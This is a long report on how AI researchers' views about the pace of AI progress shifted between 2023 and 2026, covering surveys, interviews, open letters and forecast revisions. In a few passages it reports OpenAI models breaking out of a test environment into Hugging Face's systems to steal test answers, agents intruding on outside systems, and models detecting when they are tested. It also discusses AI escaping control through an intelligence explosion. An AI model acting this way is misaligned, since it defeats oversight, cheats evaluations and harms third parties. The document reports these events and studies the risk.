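Two imaginary panellists could both reasonably answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to be easily impressed and call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will transform the world so obviously that everyone calls progress rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Readers therefore can't infer from the answer how probable either panellist thinks rapid progress is.

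A co-author of the report defended the question. No official statistic will settle whether AI progress was rapid, so the institute planned to compare the answers with the panel's verdict in 2030 and reward whoever came closest. That is a sensible way to encourage careful answers, but it didn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to consider progress rapid. The later AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a definite event.

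The correction did not address a second objection, that panellists who expected less than the slow scenario had no lower option. That scenario was fairly ambitious for 2025, since it included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author replied that these panellists could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. If so, panellists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do by 2030, and their answers reflect both disagreements. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another believed there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

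The contrast with company leaders also appears in forecasts about jobs. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030. That is less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend, but far from the mass unemployment some of those leaders have predicted.

### What panellists expect from slow and rapid progress

The next two surveys didn't repeat the question about 2040, but they are still useful for the argument over pace because panellists had to suppose that progress up to 2030 was either slow or rapid and forecast the consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next one, which closed on 7 July and appears to be the latest with published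 results.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2100 of such a catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert therefore expected rapid progress to save many lives but make a global catastrophe five times as likely. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Jones modelled the same trade-off but considered larger benefits. In his most hopeful cases, life expectancy doubled to 200 years, whereas these experts expected rapid progress to add ten years by 2100.

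Panellists compared two possible worlds, but nobody asked them whether a government should try to bring about one rather than the other, so their forecasts don't show support for a slowdown. A world where AI advances slowly because of a technical limit could also be quite different from one where governments have held it back. A question in the spring survey came closer to measuring attitudes, with 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

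The median expert on the panel put the chance at 50% that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

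### Interviews with 25 researchers

Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, but nobody can ask them follow-up questions, as an interviewer could. Severin Field, who ran the small survey on when to build AGI, also interviewed researchers about whether AI will automate AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025, each 40 to 60 minutes long. It defines an intelligence explosion as recursive self-improvement that speeds up until it no longer needs people.

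Of the 182 researchers invited for interviews, 25 agreed. Seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations from other interviewees. Some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

| Where interviewees worked | Number |
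|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 7 |
| Formerly at frontier companies | 4 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 |

Field read the transcripts and identified the themes. To sort interviewees into categories, such as how worried they were, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify each transcript, with "unsure" as an option. No second person coded the themes independently, so nobody measured how often another reader would have sorted the answers differently.

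Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other AI risks worse. One nonprofit researcher said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they raised the danger that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else.

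The 80% figure can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because the team looked for people who had thought about the subject, many of them recommended by others who had, and asked them directly how worried they were. When the UCL survey asked researchers to come up with a worry themselves, very few named existential risk. The interviews also took place at a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone had become more or less worried since 2023. They are useful for the reasons people gave, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus among AI researchers.

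### Company staff and academics on explosive growth

Interviewees disagreed most clearly over whether today's methods will lead to automated research. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvements would be enough. One company scientist expected models to become very good at coding first, and then at machine-learning research, which consists largely of coding. The scientist argued that once models could judge their own answers reliably, "one massive binding constraint, which is human time", would disappear.

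Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, because these take "a deeper level of intelligence than just brainstorming" and even experts seldom recognise them in advance. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit on progress in eleven interviews, and data in five.

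The two groups also differed in how much they discussed recursive improvement. Every interviewee at a frontier company said they regularly discussed it at work, and that colleagues or leaders encouraged these conversations. Academics had often given it little thought, and one said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees attributed the difference to culture, incentives, self-selection and what company staff see before anyone else.

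But neither group was unanimous. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and since only nine interviewees were academics, at least seven of the doubters worked outside academia. One company scientist thought the change would be "much more gradual" than people imagine, while a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

In a larger comparison using LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found almost no divide between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. They compared the groups in pairs on every question about progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. They conclude that the popular picture of sceptical economists and optimistic company employees may be wrong. In Field's earlier survey, academics and people in industry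 were also about equally doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI.

These results conflict less than they seem to. LEAP's "industry" category is broad, and only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Averaging could easily hide a difference between those 20 and everyone else. The comparison also covered subjects such as driverless cars, drug sales and electricity use, on which a lab researcher has no obvious advantage, while the interviews focused on lab researchers' daily work. The divide may therefore lie only between frontier company staff and others, and only over whether AI can automate its own development. Seven current employees are too few to show how large it is, and LEAP's low response from company staff makes it poorly suited to settling the matter.

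Field and colleagues found interviewees split on red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even those who saw automated research as a grave danger disagreed about whether to forbid it. One company researcher feared that "we may be actively harming ourselves" by banning progress that later proved harmless. A forecasting researcher pointed out that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI was doing, partly because outsiders might not otherwise know. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for their own use and a fifth expected companies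 to release them.

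## Open letters and joint statements since 2023

People who sign an open letter publicly endorse a text that somebody else wrote, and often name their employers, whereas researchers answer surveys and interviews in confidence. Six texts contain most of the public argument over the pace of AI progress since 2023.

| Date | Text | What the signatories wanted | Who signed | Result by December 2026 |
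|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | No leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Researchers and public figures, including the heads of those three companies | Wide publicity, but no specific measure to adopt |
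| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | More than 800 public figures and experts at launch, and tens of thousands of others later | No ban |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for international tools to slow automated AI research | 1,134 AI company employees on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
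| September 2026 | Paper on an intelligence explosion | Outside scrutiny of automated AI research, and ways to restrain it | 22 authors from universities, nonprofits and companies | No new federal law in the United States |
| November 2026 | Statement on Anthropic | Rejection of Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company | 92 people on the early list, few of them from AI companies | Too recent to judge |

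### From a fixed pause to tools for slowing down

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included every major developer. If companies didn't agree quickly, it said, governments should impose one. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also quoted OpenAI's remark that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and said that point had come. It did not explain why six months would be long enough to write and test the safety rules.

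Two months later, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which committed them to no view on pace. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of all the major AI companies signed it, and Elon Musk was the only company leader to sign the pause letter, but Fortune (2023) also found the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the pause letter's first signatories. The executives with the most to lose from a pause did not sign that letter, but were willing to sign a statement that required nothing specific of them.

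In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This demand was narrower than the pause letter's, since companies could go on training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. It was also stricter, because the ban had no end date, unlike the pause letter's fixed period, and the statement did not say how to judge when scientists had reached a consensus.

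By July 2026, the debate had shifted from whether companies should slow down to whether they could. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

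OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside the labs afterwards. The incident may have led some people to sign, but Anthropic had already argued in published research in June that the world lacked tools to control the pace of AI's acceleration.

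Nate Soares thought the employees' text played down the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, prefers Soares's wording but thinks that many fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to the idea that companies must wait for an agreement. He says the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post). If he is right, companies could partly slow down now, and a request for international tools lets them put that off.

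### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explained more fully what such tools might be and why the world might need them. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They are concerned with an acceleration that would compress years of AI advances into months or less, and they think better software alone could cause it.

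Their argument depends on a number they call r, the returns to research effort. As AI takes over research, each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. An earlier study of three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

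Computing power and training time could well be obstacles too. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and nobody knows how much they would need as models grow. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a year's progress every five weeks unless developers can keep improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to, but don't know how much improvement this would allow. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one.

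They want policymakers to consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also suggest preparing ways to verify international agreements and to pause particular research in data centres. They warn, however, that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favourite. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) presented the paper as a warning from some of the field's foremost researchers. Because the authors signed a detailed argument that includes their doubts, it is probably better evidence of their views than a signature under one sentence would be.

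### Signatures from inside the companies

Company staff had begun to organise before 2026. In a June 2024 letter covered by The Spokesman-Review, current and former employees of leading labs wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, hundreds of serving staff openly signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The named signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

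These employees also had much less to fear from their managers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Anthropic publicly supported the petition. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued that staff letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. But *Pacing the Frontier* was aimed at the American government, which the commenter thought unlikely to give up control over an important military technology.

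The shift from outsiders to insiders also came partly from people changing jobs. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the 2023 extinction statement as professors at Berkeley. By July 2026, Song was a vice president at Meta and Dragan a vice president at Google, so their names now counted as company support for a cause they had joined as academics. An academic affiliation can also obscure a company role. Two months after Song signed as a Meta executive, the intelligence-explosion paper listed her as a Berkeley author.

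Unusually for an open letter, outsiders could estimate how many people could have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who took first-day signatures from the website and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who had signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
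| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some people who signed as Google employees worked in other parts of the company. All of the shares were also based on early signature counts. By 2 August, when Willison (2026) described the list in *Open letters about AI development*, it had grown to 1,324 names, 17% more than on the first day. Both the signatory counts and the staff totals include recruiters and salespeople, so the shares are of all staff rather than of researchers.

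### What a list of names can show

The signatures on an open letter show only who was willing to be publicly associated with it, so the views of non-signers remain unknown. In Trask's count, 96% of employees at the three companies did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have disagreed with it, but they may also have been on holiday, disliked petitions or found the text too weak. Actual support could therefore have been anywhere from 4% to 100%. A survey such as AI Impacts' records disagreement as well as support.

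Open petitions are even harder to interpret because anyone can add a name. The superintelligence statement had 71,390 signatures in an early count on the Future of Life Institute's website, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of its open letters later showed 134,015. An institute letter from February 2024, which asked world leaders to address AI along with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, has 2,672 signatures. Publicity probably explains more of the gap than any change in people's beliefs between the two letters.

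Organisers have also had trouble checking names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) reported that some people were "incorrectly and maliciously added" to the pause letter after it spread on social media earlier than planned. The institute then improved its checks and said that the names at the top of the list were genuine. For the extinction statement, the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. A few hundred verified names with job titles are better evidence of researchers' views than tens of thousands of unverified names.

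Even a genuine signature can leave a person's opinion unclear. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories of the pause letter fully agreed with it. The OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also held different views. Leo Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but considered it negligent not to have a plan. Vie McCoy opposed stopping and, as McCoy assured accelerationist followers, was determined not to let a pause last forever. All four found the text acceptable because it called only for the means to slow down.

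### Who had signed in 2023

Several prominent signatories in 2026 had already publicly accepted in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Amodei, Song, Dragan, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto signed the extinction statement and later helped write the intelligence-explosion paper.

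Bengio signed the pause letter. Amodei did not, but by September 2026 he was calling for slower growth in an essay of his own. He may not have rejected in 2023 what he accepted in 2026, because a person could consistently oppose the immediate halt demanded by the pause letter and support the preparations called for in *Pacing the Frontier*. Published lists also don't record refusals, so someone whose name is missing may have declined to sign, never heard of the letter, or had an employer who discouraged signing.

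Some signatories' comments are more informative. McCoy called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", which suggests that earlier letters had not seemed so. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she revised her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace a shock. Chan's and Rahtz's comments are direct evidence that the progress they observed contributed to their concern, though people who write comments may not be typical even of signatories.

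As a group, Meta's staff shifted the most towards signing. TIME noted that Meta employees were absent from the extinction statement in 2023, but 62 had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. Some of that change came from hiring, as in Song's case.

### Objections about present harms and open models

Many researchers who study AI's current harms thought the 2023 texts directed attention to the wrong problems. The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Days after the letter appeared, they published a reply objecting to its emphasis on hypothetical powerful minds. They wanted regulators to address companies' existing practices, including exploiting workers and taking data, and to make companies disclose how they built their systems.

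The pause letter did address present harms, though critics said it ignored them. It raised propaganda and job losses before it mentioned losing control of civilisation, and it called for ways to identify synthetic content and for liability when AI causes harm. But the critics were right about its main demand, because a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on sale, along with whatever harm it was doing.

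The objection applies more fully to the extinction statement, whose single sentence mentions no present harm. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to address only those. He answered the accusation of indifference, but not the worry that warnings of extinction would use up politicians' limited time.

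Other researchers worried that fear of AI would lead governments to restrict access to it. In October 2023, just before Britain's AI safety summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in favour of openness. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies would not protect people.

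*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, made a similar argument with much wealthier backers. Willison reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. The companies defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, arguing that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and hides flaws from outsiders. Willison sees the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, which were a reasonable fear after the suspension of one of Anthropic's models in June.

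The open-weights letter was signed by companies, many of which sell chips or computing services that open models increase demand for, so it doesn't measure researchers' opinions. It also isn't strictly a call for speed, and OpenAI, which signed later, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as well. The two positions are compatible if governments slow only the most advanced work, but a slowdown would be harder to enforce if developers everywhere could download strong models and improve them. Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later it published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models but warning that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

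### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against the company. Signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' more specific charges, including that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary in February, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei had signed the same organisation's extinction statement three years earlier.

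Guillaume Verdon, Nate Soares and Gary Marcus all signed, and they hold three of the four combinations of forecast and preference described at the start. LeCun, who holds the fourth, is not on the early list. Verdon and Soares want opposite things, so one cannot infer from their agreement about Anthropic how fast either thinks AI should develop. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

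The statement brought together people who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over present harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a persistent critic of the philosophy behind much AI safety work, signed alongside Soares and Max Tegmark, the founder of the institute that wrote the pause letter. However, nobody on the early list of signatories gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as a current employer, although more than a thousand people at those companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than four months before. The statement's introduction accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing to build superintelligence, so an employee of any of these companies who signed it would have been criticising their own employer. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* had not required that.

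## Individual researchers who changed their minds and those who did not

Some researchers have spoken and written enough since 2023 to show whether their views have changed. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in the spring of 2023 so he could talk freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Days later he posted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

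Hinton changed his mind partly because language models could do things he hadn't expected so soon, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of one model can study different material and then pool what they have learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly in words. That argument would have been just as sound ten years earlier, but apparently he acted on it only after seeing capable models.

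Hinton has given differing estimates of the danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling 10% a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but also as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was above 50%. He explained that the higher number was his own impression, and that he gave a lower one in public because other people he knew were less worried. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His public figure has therefore hardly changed, although models have improved enormously.

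Hinton changed his view on policy after he changed his timeline. He didn't sign the pause letter in 2023, because he thought China would carry on if Americans stopped. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

Yoshua Bengio changed his forecast and his policy views at about the same time. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and told a US Senate subcommittee that July that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit. A month earlier he had published the intelligence-explosion paper with senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so he evidently sees working with company researchers as different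 from working for their employers.

### Longer timelines in 2025

In 2025, some of the people who had taken the possibility of very fast progress most seriously pushed back their expected dates for AGI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments for a sudden acceleration that year, which might have given models an eight-hour time horizon by August, but this didn't happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons on tasks designed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up by less than he had thought possible, and GPT-5 had not brought a very large jump.

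Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said models still couldn't learn continuously from experience or use a computer reliably, and that fixing this would take years of ordinary work. He joked afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party. The interview encouraged others to expect slower progress, though he hadn't announced a change of mind. By January 2026 he was reporting that agents wrote about 80% of his code, up from about 20% in November. This needn't have changed his date for AGI, since coding was never his main reason for doubt.

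The most publicised shift to longer timelines came from Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030. *The Guardian* reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and similar articles contained substantial errors.

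Some of the confusion came from mistaking the most likely year for the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were already later. The delay was therefore real but smaller than it seemed to readers who took 2027 as the median. Journalists also attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the group's website that was based on the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected slower progress.

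### Shorter timelines in 2026

Kokotajlo soon returned to earlier dates. One milestone his group tracks is the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

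The April revision was based only partly on new measurements. The time horizons of recent models had grown faster than expected, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting that AI would automate AI research even sooner.

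In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later they made a much larger revision. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration from AI by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI.

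Patel revised his view three days after they did. The Limitless Podcast interviewed him in July 2025 (*Dwarkesh Patel*, 2025) and summarised his view as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that even earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. Patel is a podcaster rather than an AI researcher, but he explains his change of view in more detail than most researchers have.

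Progress in mathematics impressed Patel most. By his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. But progress on proofs doesn't necessarily mean progress in AI research. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies need those abilities much less than mathematicians do. A company mostly wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and researchers can often find these by persistently trying combinations of known ideas.

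The evidence from mathematics therefore persuaded him only because he accepted that analogy. Someone who thinks AI research depends on choosing the right question could see the same proofs and keep a longer timeline. Patel also relied on more direct evidence, including METR's findings and Anthropic's report that Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He had spent the previous three months debating the subject with people who disagreed with him.

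Paul Christiano's views changed even more. In October 2023 he gave AI a 15% chance of being able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Neither milestone is precise, but both require AI far beyond human ability, so the difference in wording can't explain much of the shift.

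He had already sounded much more worried in September. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". METR published its report on Anthropic in November, so the report may have strengthened his alarm but can't have started it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their internal pace, so people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier. He also worries that some have overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

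### Resignations and warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 became the best-known protest of the year, but it isn't clear that he had changed his mind about the danger. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In his resignation thread, he accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake. People at Anthropic do understand it, in his view, but they believe that nobody else would act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first, a gamble he calls hubristic.

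Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he quit Anthropic because of the pressure to race, combined with models becoming harder to monitor. He said that models can now detect when people are testing them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that a company under such pressure would eventually do so. He left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

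Coxon saw the incidents in which AI agents intruded on outside systems as evidence of danger, but he also thought they had made it easier for American companies to agree to control the pace of AI progress. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

Many of those who then supported him were making public an opinion they already held. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called such worries common among her peers, as Zeteo reports. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. None of these three statements describes a change of mind. They show that fear had become easier to express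 in public, but not that it had grown.

Other statements came closer to a change of view. In 2026, Aidan Clark of OpenAI asked for the first time whether AI was moving too fast. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His wording allows some further scaling at full speed, so he was setting a near-term limit rather than calling for an immediate stop.

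David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He argued in *The Atlantic* that companies should run AI labs like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants labs to operate differently, which someone could support without favouring a pause.

### Researchers who still expect slower change

Yann LeCun has not changed his view of the danger from AI. In June 2023 he called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and in Seoul in October 2026 he again dismissed the idea of AI ruling over people. His timeline is shorter than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and said this was compatible with Sam Altman's forecast, though he warned that it could take much longer. His belief that current language models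 are the wrong design has been steadier than his timeline. He can consistently hold that belief and still expect another method to succeed fairly soon.

Andrew Ng has also kept his position. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and when the pause letter appeared in March 2023, he called a moratorium a terrible idea. He tested his opinion that year, first by discussing extinction with Hinton and then by trying, without success, to persuade GPT-4 to start a simulated nuclear war. The experiment was a weak test of what later and more independent systems might do, but it shows that he hadn't ignored the argument.

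In late 2025 Ng told NBC News that existing methods wouldn't reach AGI by themselves, because training a model was still so complicated and depended so heavily on manual work. Events could undermine this reason more easily than a general doubt about machine intelligence. It will no longer hold if AI takes over much of the manual work, as Anthropic's figures suggest has begun to happen at that company.

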